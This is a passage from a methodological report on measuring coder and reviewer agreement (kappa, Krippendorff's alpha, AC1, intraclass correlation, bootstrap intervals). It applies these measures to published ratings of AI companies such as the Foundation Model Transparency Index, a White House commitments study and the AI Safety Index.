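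The value of kappa can depend heavily on how disagreements are weighted. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reanalysed diagnoses by two neurologists who had each placed 149 patients from Winnipeg in one of four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 patients and neighbouring classes for another 64, while 17 patients were two classes apart and 4 were three apart. Unweighted kappa is 0.21, linear weights raise it to 0.38 and quadratic weights to 0.52 (own calculations from the published table).

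An index's scoring formula usually determines which weights to use, because it converts levels into points. If "partial" earns half a point and "full" earns one, confusing "none" with "full" changes the score twice as much as confusing "none" with "partial", and linear weights reflect that. If the levels are unevenly spaced, the gap in points can serve as the weight. Quadratic weights make sense if the team considers large errors much worse than small ones, but they usually give a higher agreement figure, so a team that uses them should report that it did.

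AC2 applies weights of this kind to AC1, and it can differ from alpha as sharply as AC1 does. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated the evidence and justifications that language models produced for German claims. Across six qualities, alpha ranged from −0.04 to 0.42 and AC2 from 0.65 to 0.88. On the quality with the lowest alpha, the annotators' scores differed by an average of only 0.46 points out of 10. The paper attributes the low alphas to a narrow spread of scores. That is a reasonable defence if readers only want to know roughly how good the justifications were, but it wouldn't make the scores reliable enough for a ranking. If nine companies all score between 7 and 8, coders who differ by half a point can't reliably say which is better.

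### More coders and missing codes

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more coders by looking at pairs. If two of three coders say yes to an item and one says no, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item counts as a third. For c coders, with n_k of them choosing code k:

agreement on an item = sum of n_k × (n_k − 1) / (c × (c − 1))

For Fleiss's kappa, Po is the share of coder pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Pe is the sum of the squared overall shares of each code, and the rest of the formula is the same as for Cohen's kappa. Suppose three coders score 50 items. All three say yes to 10 and no to 34, and they split on 6, with a majority for yes on 3 of these. One of the three pairs agrees on each split item, so Po is (44 + 6 × 1/3) / 50, or 0.92. Yes makes up 39 of the 150 codes, or 26%, so Pe is 0.26² + 0.74², or 0.615, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.79.

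*Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) traces Fleiss's kappa to Scott's pi, an older coefficient that Cohen criticised when he proposed his own kappa in 1960. Despite its name, Fleiss's kappa therefore doesn't generalise Cohen's. Pi, Fleiss's kappa and alpha all pool the coders' codes before estimating chance agreement, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each coder's code frequencies separately. In the Winnipeg data, one neurologist diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 84 patients and the other in 44. Cohen's formula gives a lower estimate of chance agreement when coders differ this much, so kappa is 0.21 and alpha is 0.18 (own calculation).

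Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider it a serious fault that Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each coder's separate distribution of ratings, since a consistent difference between coders is itself evidence of unreliability. Artstein and Poesio are less critical, arguing that an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst will often disagree, but when both say "buy", their advice deserves more trust than the same advice from two optimists. They still recommend estimating chance agreement from the coders' pooled ratings when measuring reproducibility. A reliability check for an index should measure reproducibility, so alpha is the better choice, although the difference is usually small.

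Alpha also works when some coders have skipped some items. If m coders scored an item, each pair of differing codes on it adds 1/(m − 1) to the observed disagreement, and an item with only one code drops out. The general formula is:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × Σ(o × δ²) / Σ(n_c × n_k × δ²)

Both sums run over every pair of different codes c and k. In the first, o is the observed disagreement between the two codes, summed over items. In the second, n_c and n_k are the numbers of times coders used each code, and n is the total number of codes assigned, excluding any that is the only code for its item. δ² weights each disagreement by how serious it is. For unordered categories it is always 1, and for numerical scores it is the squared difference between them. For ranks, δ is the number of codes between the two levels plus half the number at the two levels themselves.

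Krippendorff works through an example with four coders and 12 items in which 7 of the 48 codes are missing. Alpha is 0.74 when the codes 1 to 5 are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as numbers. The numeric version fits most indices best, because their formulas add and average the codes.

A code counts as missing here only if the coder never scored the item. If coders also leave the cell blank when they look for a policy and find none, alpha drops every item where one of two coders found a policy and the other didn't, and the published figure leaves out some of the most important disagreements.

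### Labels and cut-offs

Many studies describe their kappa values with labels from Landis and Koch: "poor" below 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch introduced the labels to discuss their multiple sclerosis example and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Even in that example, the neurologists' agreement is "fair" with linear weights and "moderate" with quadratic weights.

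The labels are even less suitable for other statistics. In the invented table, agreement is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The same problem occurs with real diagnoses of personality disorders in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, where one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the labels to AC1.

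The other common standard treats alpha above 0.80 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace it to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook and to a 1996 article by Jean Carletta, which brought it to computational linguistics. The textbook was much more cautious about the 0.67 threshold than later users were. By 2004 Krippendorff called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Another textbook, from 2002, concluded that only 0.90 would satisfy everyone.

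None of these figures is based on how much error a particular conclusion can tolerate, and Artstein and Poesio admit that choosing an adequate level is "little more than a black art". A cut-off is still useful if a team commits to it before coding, because the team can't then lower it to fit the result. But the level should depend on the conclusions drawn from the index. Ranking companies that are one point apart requires more reliable codes than sorting companies into leaders and laggards.

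Agreement "significantly better than chance" is only weak evidence of reliability, since coders who have read the documents should beat chance easily. Readers need a confidence interval to see how far agreement might fall below the minimum.

### Confidence intervals that respect the structure of an index

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for an agreement statistic is the bootstrap. A computer draws a new sample from the existing data, with replacement, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Hayes and Krippendorff apply it to five coders who rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political candidate. Alpha was 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. The chance that the true value was below 0.70 was only about 1%, but the chance that it was below 0.80 was 95%, so the coding would very likely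 fail a required minimum of 0.80.

Hayes and Krippendorff resample pairs of codes and require the items to be independent of one another, but items in an index are not. Coders may disagree about a company on many indicators if its documents are badly written, or about an indicator for many companies if its rule is vague. Resampling single codes breaks up these clusters of disagreement and can make the confidence interval far too narrow.

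The remedy is to resample whole companies:

1. From the 10 companies in the invented example, draw 10 at random with replacement. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each company drawn, take both coders' codes on every indicator. A company drawn twice counts twice.
3. Calculate the agreement rate and alpha from these codes.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, sort the results and read off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

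To resample indicators, draw 10 indicators instead and keep the codes of all the companies on each.

Suppose the six disagreements in the invented table all concern the same indicator, at six different companies. The interval for the agreement rate is 89% to 98% when resampling single codes, 91% to 97% when resampling companies, and 82% to 100% when resampling indicators (own calculations). The last interval is the widest because the agreement rate then depends on how many indicators with vague rules are drawn. The one vague indicator is missing from about a third of the resamples and appears three times in some others.

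The team should choose what to resample based on the claim it wants to make. Resampling companies indicates how agreement might change if the team applied the same indicators to other companies, while resampling indicators shows how it might change with other questions of the same kind. A team that wants to make both claims should report both intervals. With only a dozen companies, either interval is rough and probably still too narrow. When "yes" answers are rare, some resamples will contain none, so alpha is undefined for them. The team should report how often this happened instead of silently discarding those resamples.

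The jackknife, which Gwet also describes, is simpler and needs only a spreadsheet. It leaves out one item at a time, and it works the same way with whole companies or indicators. With k indicators, it gives k values of the statistic, each calculated without one indicator. The standard error is the square root of the product of (k − 1)/k and the sum of the squared differences between these values and their average. In the example, leaving out the vague indicator raises agreement to 100% and leaving out any other lowers it to 93.3%, which gives a standard error of 6 percentage points. The individual values also show which indicator is responsible for the disagreement.

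All these intervals treat the coders as fixed. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual formulas account for the selection of items but not of raters. A narrow interval for two experienced colleagues therefore doesn't predict how closely two newcomers would agree, and finding that out requires having more people code.

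### Why each indicator needs its own figure

In the example, the overall agreement rate of 94% combines nine indicators with perfect agreement and one with 40%. A reader who sees only the overall rate won't know that one indicator is close to useless.

A pooled kappa or alpha can also be high simply because some indicators are met more often than others. Suppose almost every company publishes a safety policy and almost none publishes its training data. Two coders who know this ignore the documents, and each codes yes for a random 90% of companies on the first indicator and a random 10% on the second. On either indicator alone, their kappa is 0 on average, because their codes contain no information about individual companies. But if the team pools the two indicators, half of all codes are yes, so chance agreement is 50%. Actual agreement is 82%, which gives a kappa of 0.64 (own calculation),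 or "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

The coders do agree about which indicator is harder to meet, but a ranking compares companies on the same indicators. Krippendorff accordingly describes alpha as evaluating reliability "one variable at a time". To get a single summary, a team can calculate the observed and expected disagreement for each indicator, sum each across all the indicators, and then apply alpha's formula to the two totals. In this example, the result would be about 0. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* offers a comparable method for AC1, with a test of whether agreement differs between groups of items.

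An index of 13 companies has only 13 items per indicator. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found that weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of levels. For a small index, it's better to publish simple counts for each indicator, such as "coders agreed on 11 of 13 companies and both coded yes for 2", and to report alpha only for the whole index and for groups of similar indicators.

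Some indicators will look bad by chance. If coders disagree on 10% of items regardless of the indicator, then in an index of 100 indicators and 13 companies, about 13 indicators will have three or more disagreements and fewer than one will have five or more (own calculation). An indicator with five disagreements therefore probably has a faulty rule, while one with three is worth rechecking but may be fine. For indicators with more than two possible codes, *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises also checking the figure for each category, since the average can hide low agreement on one confusing category.

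irrCAC, a free package for the statistical language R, calculates the agreement rate, kappa, alpha and AC1 from raw codes, and a short script can repeat the calculation for each indicator and each resample. The table below lists suitable statistics for each type of code. The agreement rate belongs next to all of them except the last, the intraclass correlation, which compares differences between companies with differences between the experts who grade them.

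| Type of code | Two coders | Three or more coders |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no or unordered categories | Alpha or Cohen's kappa | Alpha or Fleiss's kappa |
| The same, with one answer rare | Alpha and the table of counts, with AC1 as an addition | Alpha and the counts, with AC1 as an addition |
| Ordered levels | Alpha for ranks, or weighted kappa | Alpha for ranks |
| Levels that the index adds up as points | Alpha for numbers, or kappa weighted by the gap in points | Alpha for numbers |
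| Any of these, with some items not coded by everyone | Alpha | Alpha |
| Grades from a panel of experts | Intraclass correlation | Intraclass correlation |

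## What published agreement figures mean for company scores

The first three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index each reported an agreement rate. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), two researchers answered 100 yes-or-no questions about each of ten companies and gave the same answer on 85.2% of the 1,000 items. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported 85.3% agreement on 1,400 items, and Wan and colleagues (2025) reported 89.4% on 1,300. SaferAI's ratings have no comparable figure because nobody double-coded them.

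These rates measure agreement on individual codes, but most readers look at totals and ranks. To judge whether a company belongs in third place, they need to know how much ordinary disagreement between coders could change its total.

### Estimating the missing kappas

Bommasani and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.67 for 2023 and called it "substantial", which is correct on Landis and Koch's scale. The 2024 and 2025 papers give only the agreement rate in their accounts of the scoring.

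Readers can estimate the missing kappas for 2024 and 2025 from the average scores. If both coders said yes at a rate p equal to the average score, chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)². In 2023 the average was 37 out of 100, so chance agreement is 0.534 and kappa is (0.852 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534), or 0.68. This is close to the reported kappa, so the method works well enough here. It gives about 0.70 for 2024, when the average was 57.93, and 0.78 for 2025, when it was 40.69 (own calculations).

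The estimate for 2025 is probably a little high because the published average includes points that companies gained after the coding, an average of 9.71 each. At the original average of about 31, kappa is 0.75.

Agreement between coders hardly changed from 2023 to 2024, although they scored a different kind of evidence. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 the companies submitted reports that addressed each indicator. Bommasani and colleagues expected these reports to make scoring less subjective. The indicators and the standard for a point stayed the same. Missing documents were therefore probably not the main cause of disagreement, though the new reports may also have contained more borderline disclosures.

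Agreement rose in 2025, after the team rewrote all but 9 of the 100 indicators. One old indicator gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Its replacement requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. More precise rules may explain the improvement, but the set of companies also changed, and coders easily agree about a company that discloses almost nothing.

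All these kappas pool the 100 indicators, which inflates kappa when some indicators are much easier to meet than others. In 2023, for example, every company disclosed what types of input its model accepts, and none disclosed who had created its training data.

The published scores allow a rough correction for chance agreement because they show how many companies met each of the 65 indicators on the model and the resources behind it. Two coders who guessed yes at the overall rate would disagree on 44% of these items. If they guessed yes at each indicator's own rate, they would disagree on 29%. The real coders disagreed on 14.8% of all items, so kappa is about 0.66 using the overall rate and roughly 0.5 using the indicator rates (own calculation, which uses final scores and assumes that these 65 indicators had the average rate of disagreement). The lower figure is more relevant to a ranking.

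### Why agreement in the White House study was at most moderate

Wang and colleagues had two coders score 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. The coders agreed on 363 of 480 codes, or 75.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement" but give no kappa for it. On Landis and Koch's scale, "substantial" agreement requires a kappa above 0.60, which yes-or-no codes with 75.6% agreement cannot reach, however the codes are distributed.

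The proof needs only the disagreement rate d, which is 117/480, or 0.244. Kappa equals 1 − d / (1 − Pe), where Pe is chance agreement, so kappa is highest when Pe is lowest. The lowest possible Pe follows in three steps:

1. Let p be the average of the two coders' shares of yes, and g the difference between those shares. Multiplying out the formula for chance agreement gives Pe = p² + (1 − p)² − g²/2.
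2. The sum p² + (1 − p)² is never below 0.5, the value it takes when half of all codes are yes.
3. The coders' shares of yes can differ only because of items on which they disagree, so g is never larger than d.

Chance agreement is therefore at least 0.5 − d²/2, which is 0.470 here. Kappa is at most 1 − 0.244 / 0.530, or 0.54, which Landis and Koch call moderate. The general form of the limit is:

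kappa ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

Kappa would reach 0.54 only if half of all codes were yes and the same coder said yes on every disputed item. If both coders instead said yes to 53.3% of items, the average score, kappa would be 0.51. By the same formula, two coders in any other study must agree on at least 79% of yes-or-no items before kappa can exceed 0.60 (own calculations).

Wang and colleagues may have meant "substantial" in its everyday sense. They blame the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments and on differences in how much detail companies publish. Two coders who started with the finished criteria would probably agree more often.

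### From disagreements to points

Suppose that disagreements are independent of one another and that each is equally likely to favour either coder. Each indicator then adds 1, 0 or −1 to the difference between the two coders' totals for a company, with a variance of d. For an index with n equally weighted indicators, the standard deviation of that difference, in percentage points, is:

100 × √(d / n)

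The standard deviation measures the typical size of the difference, and about one difference in three is larger. For the White House study, it is 100 × √(0.244 / 30), or 9.0 points, which is equivalent to 2.7 of the 30 indicators.

| Rating | Agreement rate | Kappa | Average disagreements per company | Typical difference between two coders' totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 85.2% | 0.67 (reported) | 14.8 of 100 | 3.8 points |
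| Transparency index, 2024 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (estimated) | 14.7 of 100 | 3.8 points |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 89.4% | 0.75 to 0.78 (estimated) | 10.6 of 100 | 3.3 points |
| White House study | 75.6% | at most 0.54 | 7.3 of 30 | 9.0 points |

The last column and the kappas marked as estimated or "at most" are this report's own calculations. The White House study has the largest error partly because its coders disagreed more and partly because it has fewer indicators. With 100 indicators and the same disagreement rate, its error would be 4.9 points.

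In the White House study, OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. Adjacent companies are exactly one indicator, or 3.3 points, apart. If each coder's errors are independent, the gap between two companies scored by one coder also has a standard deviation of 9.0 points. If OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator in the average of many coders' scores, a single new coder would still put Anthropic ahead about 29% of the time and score the two equal about 14% of the time (own calculation).

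The study's conclusions about groups are much more reliable. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, average 74.4%, while the other ten companies average 40.7%. Random coding errors largely cancel out in averages of six and ten companies, so they can't plausibly explain the 33.7-point gap.

The 2025 transparency index has a similar pattern. The gap between IBM's 95 points and the 14 points of xAI and Midjourney is far too large to be coding noise. But seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, scored between 26 and 46. Adjacent companies in that group are 3.3 points apart on average, which is also the typical difference between two coders' totals for one company, so their order is uncertain unless the later discussion between coders removed much of the error.

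### What discussion can repair

Both teams settled disagreements by discussion before publishing, between the two researchers for the transparency index and among all the authors for the White House study. The figures above describe the codes before these discussions, so they may overstate the error in the published scores.

How much discussion helps depends on why the coders disagreed. Bommasani and colleagues give two main reasons for 2023: one researcher had overlooked relevant information, or the two had interpreted the scoring rule differently. Discussion corrects oversights well, because the researcher who found the document can show it to the other. The reported kappa of 0.67 suggests that this happened. It implies that the coders originally said yes to about 34% of items, while the final average was 37. Company rebuttals account for about one point of that increase. Finding overlooked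 documents would help explain the rest, because it changes a no to a yes.

Differences of interpretation are harder to correct, because two researchers can agree that a vague paragraph deserves the point while another pair might agree that it doesn't. If discussion settled half of the disagreements the way any team would and the other half arbitrarily, the typical difference between two teams' totals in the White House study would be 6.4 points, still almost twice the gap between neighbouring companies at the top of the ranking. For that difference to fall to 3.3 points, two teams could disagree on only one of the 30 indicators per company (own calculations).

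The formula assumes that disagreements about a company are independent, but a coder who finds a company's documents persuasive may give it the benefit of the doubt on many indicators, which would increase the standard deviation. If r is the correlation between the coder differences on any two indicators for the same company, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1) × r). A correlation of only 0.05 would raise the figure for the White House study from 9.0 to 14.1 points, and the figure for the 2025 transparency index from 3.3 to 7.9 points (own calculations). The factor is larger for an index with many indicators because more errors add up in the same direction.

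A coder who is equally strict with every company distorts the ranking less. Two such coders may give very different totals, but the order of the companies stays roughly the same as long as the same people score all of them. If different pairs of coders score different companies, differences in strictness also affect the ranking.

The coders in the transparency index belonged to the team that ran it, so outside coders might agree less. Bommasani and colleagues mention in a footnote that later editions might use outside coders to make the results more reproducible, but the 2025 edition still used team members.

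EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, argued in a critique of the 2023 index that disagreement between coders should lead to error bars or a lower score on the disputed item. Error bars are better, because a lower score would penalise a company for a rule that the index's makers wrote badly. The formula gives every company the same rough error bar, although coders probably disagree more about companies with patchy documents.

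Better error bars require both coders' original codes. The public repository of the Foundation Model Transparency Index lists indicators, scores, company reports and charts, but not the two researchers' separate codes. Wang and colleagues released final scores with justifications, but not separate codes either. Even without releasing every code, both teams could print each coder's original total next to the final score, so readers could see which positions in the ranking depended on the coders' discussion.

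### Errors that agreement doesn't reveal

After scoring, the makers of the transparency index invite companies to object, which provides some evidence about errors both coders made. In 2023 all ten companies replied, and eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each. Bommasani and colleagues rejected most of the objections, but the eight companies' scores rose by an average of 1.25 points. The companies could cite only information that was public by 15 September 2023, so these increases should reflect corrections, not new disclosures.

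The average correction of 1.25 points is larger than Meta's lead over Hugging Face that year, and OpenAI's over Stability AI, which were one point each. It is also larger than independent errors would produce. With a disagreement rate of 14.8%, coders who erred independently would both be wrong on only about 0.6 of a company's 100 items (own calculation). Those would be the only errors left if the coders had settled every disagreement correctly. Therefore, either their errors must not have been independent, or they must have settled some disagreements wrongly.

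The true number of errors is probably higher, because companies have no reason to report points they didn't deserve. Rebuttals therefore correct only scores that are too low. They also favour companies with staff to spare. The team that made the original decision also judges the rebuttal.

In 2025 the companies' replies raised scores by about three times the typical difference between two coders' totals. The whole increase affects the ranking, even though not all of it corrects coding errors. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, and acknowledged that the scores partly reflect how much effort companies put in. A company could therefore rank below a competitor with similar practices because it engaged less with the team, and higher agreement between coders wouldn't change that.

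EleutherAI's critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), concerns a much larger discrepancy. Lambert and three co-authors published the first version in the month the index appeared. They focused on BLOOM-Z, an openly released language model from a research collaboration led by Hugging Face. The index gave BLOOM-Z 53 points, while EleutherAI's revised version of the critique gives a corrected score of 85. The critics disclose that they worked on the model or belong to institutions that did.

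One of their objections concerns a factual error. The index gave BLOOM-Z no point for disclosing who owned the computers used to train it, although, according to EleutherAI, a paper linked at the start of the model's documentation contains this information. Other objections concern interpretation. EleutherAI counts at least seven points that BLOOM-Z lost because the coders didn't accept its licence as a statement of who may use the model and how.

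EleutherAI also considers more than ten questions meaningless for a model that people download and run themselves, including several about user data. In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the index's makers replied that a developer earns these points if it discloses that it doesn't store or sell user data. EleutherAI considers it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later ask about.

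EleutherAI has the better argument about the model itself, since nobody collects data from a copy that runs on a user's own computer. But for questions about distribution and use, Bommasani and colleagues assessed BLOOM-Z together with Hugging Face's online platform, where it is reasonable to ask how user data is handled. Part of the disagreement is about what the index should rate, so the score of 85 reflects different rules as well as corrected mistakes. Two coders who followed the original rules perfectly would have agreed on most of the disputed codes.

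The critics also made mistakes. In the first version, they complained that BLOOM-Z had lost points for not disclosing where its data workers lived and what they earned, although the published scores give it both points. They also put the corrected score at 87. In the revised version, they dropped the complaint about data workers and acknowledged that an earlier version had overlooked a point for releasing the full model. The index's makers had objected that open release earns points on six indicators, but EleutherAI found that GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't released openly, received points on five of them.

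Later editions changed some practices that EleutherAI had criticised. In 2024 the companies submitted their own information, partly because the researchers might have missed some in 2023. That edition also replaced BLOOM-Z with another open model, StarCoder, whose developers scored 85. The score matches EleutherAI's figure by coincidence and doesn't settle the dispute, since both the model and the method of collecting evidence had changed. In 2025 a company that lacked a figure, for example because its cloud provider measured the energy use, could earn the point by saying so and naming the provider.

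The White House study has the opposite rule for questions that don't apply. It gives companies that make no audio or image models the points for watermarking such content, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Watermarking accounts for four of the 30 indicators, so the rule can raise a company's score by as much as 13.3 points, more than the typical difference between two coders. Coders would easily agree on these points because it is usually obvious whether a company makes image models.

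Errors can also enter after coding. In the conference version of the White House study, the company scores listed in the text add up to 252 satisfied indicators, but the reported average of 53.3% requires 256. The missing four are probably Adobe's. Adobe is listed at 36.7%, between Salesforce at 50.0% and Cohere at 43.4% in a list that otherwise runs from high to low, and a score of 50.0% would fix both the order and the average (own calculation). The paper also gives two averages for the commitment on protecting model weights, 17% and 22.9%. The higher figure is impossible if, as the paper reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%. Before testing a published ranking in more elaborate ways, it's worth checking that the indicator scores add up to the published totals.

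## Checking grades given by a panel of experts

The reviewers of the AI Safety Index make much broader judgements than coders, who use a codebook to answer narrow questions such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy. In the summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, including risk assessment and governance. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 4 to 10 indicators per domain but set no fixed weights.

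The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Reviewers graded only domains relevant to their expertise, so not all seven reviewers graded every domain. The institute publishes a letter for each domain and an overall score to two decimals, but keeps the individual grades confidential.

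Outsiders therefore can't calculate how well the reviewers agreed. A domain score of 2.0, a C, could come from six Cs or from three As and three Fs. The edition contains at most 7 × 9 × 6 = 378 grades. If the institute published these grades with a code in place of each reviewer's name, anyone could measure agreement, look for harsh reviewers and recompute the ranking leaving out one reviewer at a time.

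V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, does this for the experts who rate countries on aspects of democracy. It has recruited more than 5,000 experts and never names them. But the institute has only seven reviewers and names them, so readers who know their fields might guess who gave which grades. The institute could instead run the checks itself, or ask an outside statistician to, and publish only the results.

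The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts weight the indicators and keeping grades consistent across reviewers and domains. Discretion lets a reviewer mark down a good policy that a company undermines in practice, but it also means that two reviewers who read the evidence the same way can give different grades. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. If reviewers listed the indicators that most influenced each grade, the institute could tell whether they disagreed about the evidence or about its importance.

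### Same order or same grades

The usual measure of agreement for a panel's grades is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the companies. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each grade as the overall average plus the company's quality, the reviewer's severity and random error. With V for the variance of each part, there are two versions for a single reviewer:

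absolute agreement = V_company / (V_company + V_reviewer + V_error)

consistency = V_company / (V_company + V_error)

Absolute agreement is high only if reviewers give nearly identical grades. Consistency excludes differences in severity, so it can be high even when one reviewer always grades one grade lower than another. Averaging the grades of k reviewers divides both V_reviewer and V_error by k, because individual differences partly cancel out.

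Suppose three reviewers grade four companies in one domain (invented figures):

| Company | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | B (3) | B (3) | C (2) | 2.67 |
| X | C (2) | B (3) | D (1) | 2.00 |
| Y | C (2) | C (2) | D (1) | 1.67 |
| Z | D (1) | D (1) | F (0) | 0.67 |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Reviewer C is exactly one letter harsher than reviewer A on every company. The variances come from a standard analysis of variance:

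1. Square each company average's distance from 1.75, add the squares, multiply by 3 reviewers and divide by 3 (companies minus one). The result is 2.083.
2. Do the same with the reviewer averages, multiplying by 4 companies and dividing by 2 (reviewers minus one). The result is 1.75.
3. The squared distances of all 12 grades from 1.75 add up to 10.25. Companies account for 6.25 of this and reviewers for 3.5, which leaves 0.5. Divide by 3 × 2 = 6 to get V_error, 0.083.
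4. V_company is (2.083 − 0.083) / 3, or 0.667, and V_reviewer is (1.75 − 0.083) / 4, or 0.417.

| | One reviewer | Average of three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.57 | 0.80 |

Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions, since a clear gap between them reveals a systematic difference between raters. Which version matters more depends on how people use the grades. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that differences in raters' severity matter little when researchers only want to pick the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but matter more when they compare ratings with a fixed threshold. The AI Safety Index needs both versions because it ranks companies and also assigns them letter grades against absolute standards.

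The intraclass correlation for a panel's average grade is always higher than the one for a single reviewer when the latter is between 0 and 1. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers graded medical guidelines, and the correlation was 0.73 for one reviewer and 0.91 for the average of four. The higher figure is the right one for a published average, while the lower one indicates how far readers could trust any one reviewer's grades. A panel that reports only the higher figure should say that it applies to the average.

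Small panels also give imprecise results. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval for one reviewer's consistency runs from 0.48 to 0.99 (own calculation). The intraclass correlation can be low even when reviewers nearly agree, as kappa can when one answer is rare. This might happen if the reviewers graded only the six companies that received an F in existential safety. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating journals' policies, describes low reliability with high agreement as rare but possible, and proposes reporting both. An expert panel can do this by publishing the average difference between two reviewers' grades next to the correlation.

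### A harsh reviewer in only some domains

As with a strict coder, reviewer C's severity doesn't change the order of the companies if C grades all of them. But it distorts comparisons between domains if C grades only some domains. Suppose the four companies deserve the same grades in a second domain as in the first, but only A and B grade it. The average is 2.13 in the second domain and 1.75 in the first, only because C didn't grade the second.

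The institute calls existential safety the weakest domain across the industry. When the published letter grades are converted to grade points, the companies average 0.40 in existential safety and 0.97 in governance, the next weakest domain (own calculation). The true gap may be smaller, because an F covers every score below 0.7. Stricter grading alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but outsiders can't check because they don't know who graded which domain.

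With the individual grades, the test is a regression with one term for each combination of company and domain and one for each reviewer. The reviewer terms measure severity by comparing each reviewer with others who graded the same companies and domains. A reviewer's plain average doesn't measure severity, because an expert who grades only existential safety will have a low average even if they're lenient. The regression can also estimate each domain's average as if all seven reviewers had graded it. If this adjustment changes the order of the domains, the original order depended on who graded what.

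A harsh reviewer who skips some companies can also distort the ranking. If C hadn't graded company Y, Y would have averaged 2.00 and tied with X. The bank panel in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* seems to have had this weakness. The paper infers from the decimals of the average scores that between about 3 and 10 people rated each vendor, since 4.33 fits 13/3 and 7.44 fits 67/9. A vendor could have ranked lower only because harsher raters attended its demonstration.

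### One impression in every domain

Reviewers who admire a company may give it good grades even in domains where its record is ordinary, which psychologists call a halo effect. The bank panel scored ten vendors on nine qualities, from memory to ease of use, and the nine sets of scores were almost interchangeable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely several scores move together, was 0.98. The paper concludes that the panel measured "roughly one-and-a-half constructs rather than nine", mainly because each vendor's demonstration left a single overall impression.

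For the six domains of the AI Safety Index, Cronbach's alpha is about 0.97 (own calculation from the published letter grades). This could reflect a halo effect, but a company with a large safety team may really be better at everything, and an open company supplies more evidence in every domain. Current harms differs most from the other domains, and four of its nine indicators are results from outside benchmarks. Its correlations with the other five domains range from 0.60 to 0.79, while those five correlate with one another at 0.85 to 0.97 (own calculation). Z.ai, for example, got a C- for current harms but an F in three other domains. This may be because reviewers rely less on a general impression when they have measured results, or because current harms is a different kind of quality.

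Individual grades would separate a reviewer's personal impression from a company's real strengths:

1. For each company and domain, subtract the average of the other reviewers' grades from the reviewer's own grade.
2. Subtract the reviewer's average difference in that domain, which removes severity.
3. Check whether the remaining differences for the same company point the same way across domains.

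If a reviewer gives Anthropic higher grades than colleagues do in governance, risk assessment and safety frameworks, the reviewer probably has a favourable overall view of the company. Comparing reviewers who saw the same evidence removes the effect of Anthropic's real quality. It also removes the effect of any impression the whole panel shares, so the test can't detect a shared impression.

The bank paper recommends preventing halo effects by requiring separate evidence for each quality and having specialists score different qualities. The institute already assigns domains by expertise, which should help. But if each domain had entirely different reviewers, nobody could tell whether low grades came from harsh reviewers or a weak domain. It would be better for all seven reviewers to grade one domain and divide up the rest, so that their grades on the shared domain show how severe each reviewer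 is.

### When the panel changes

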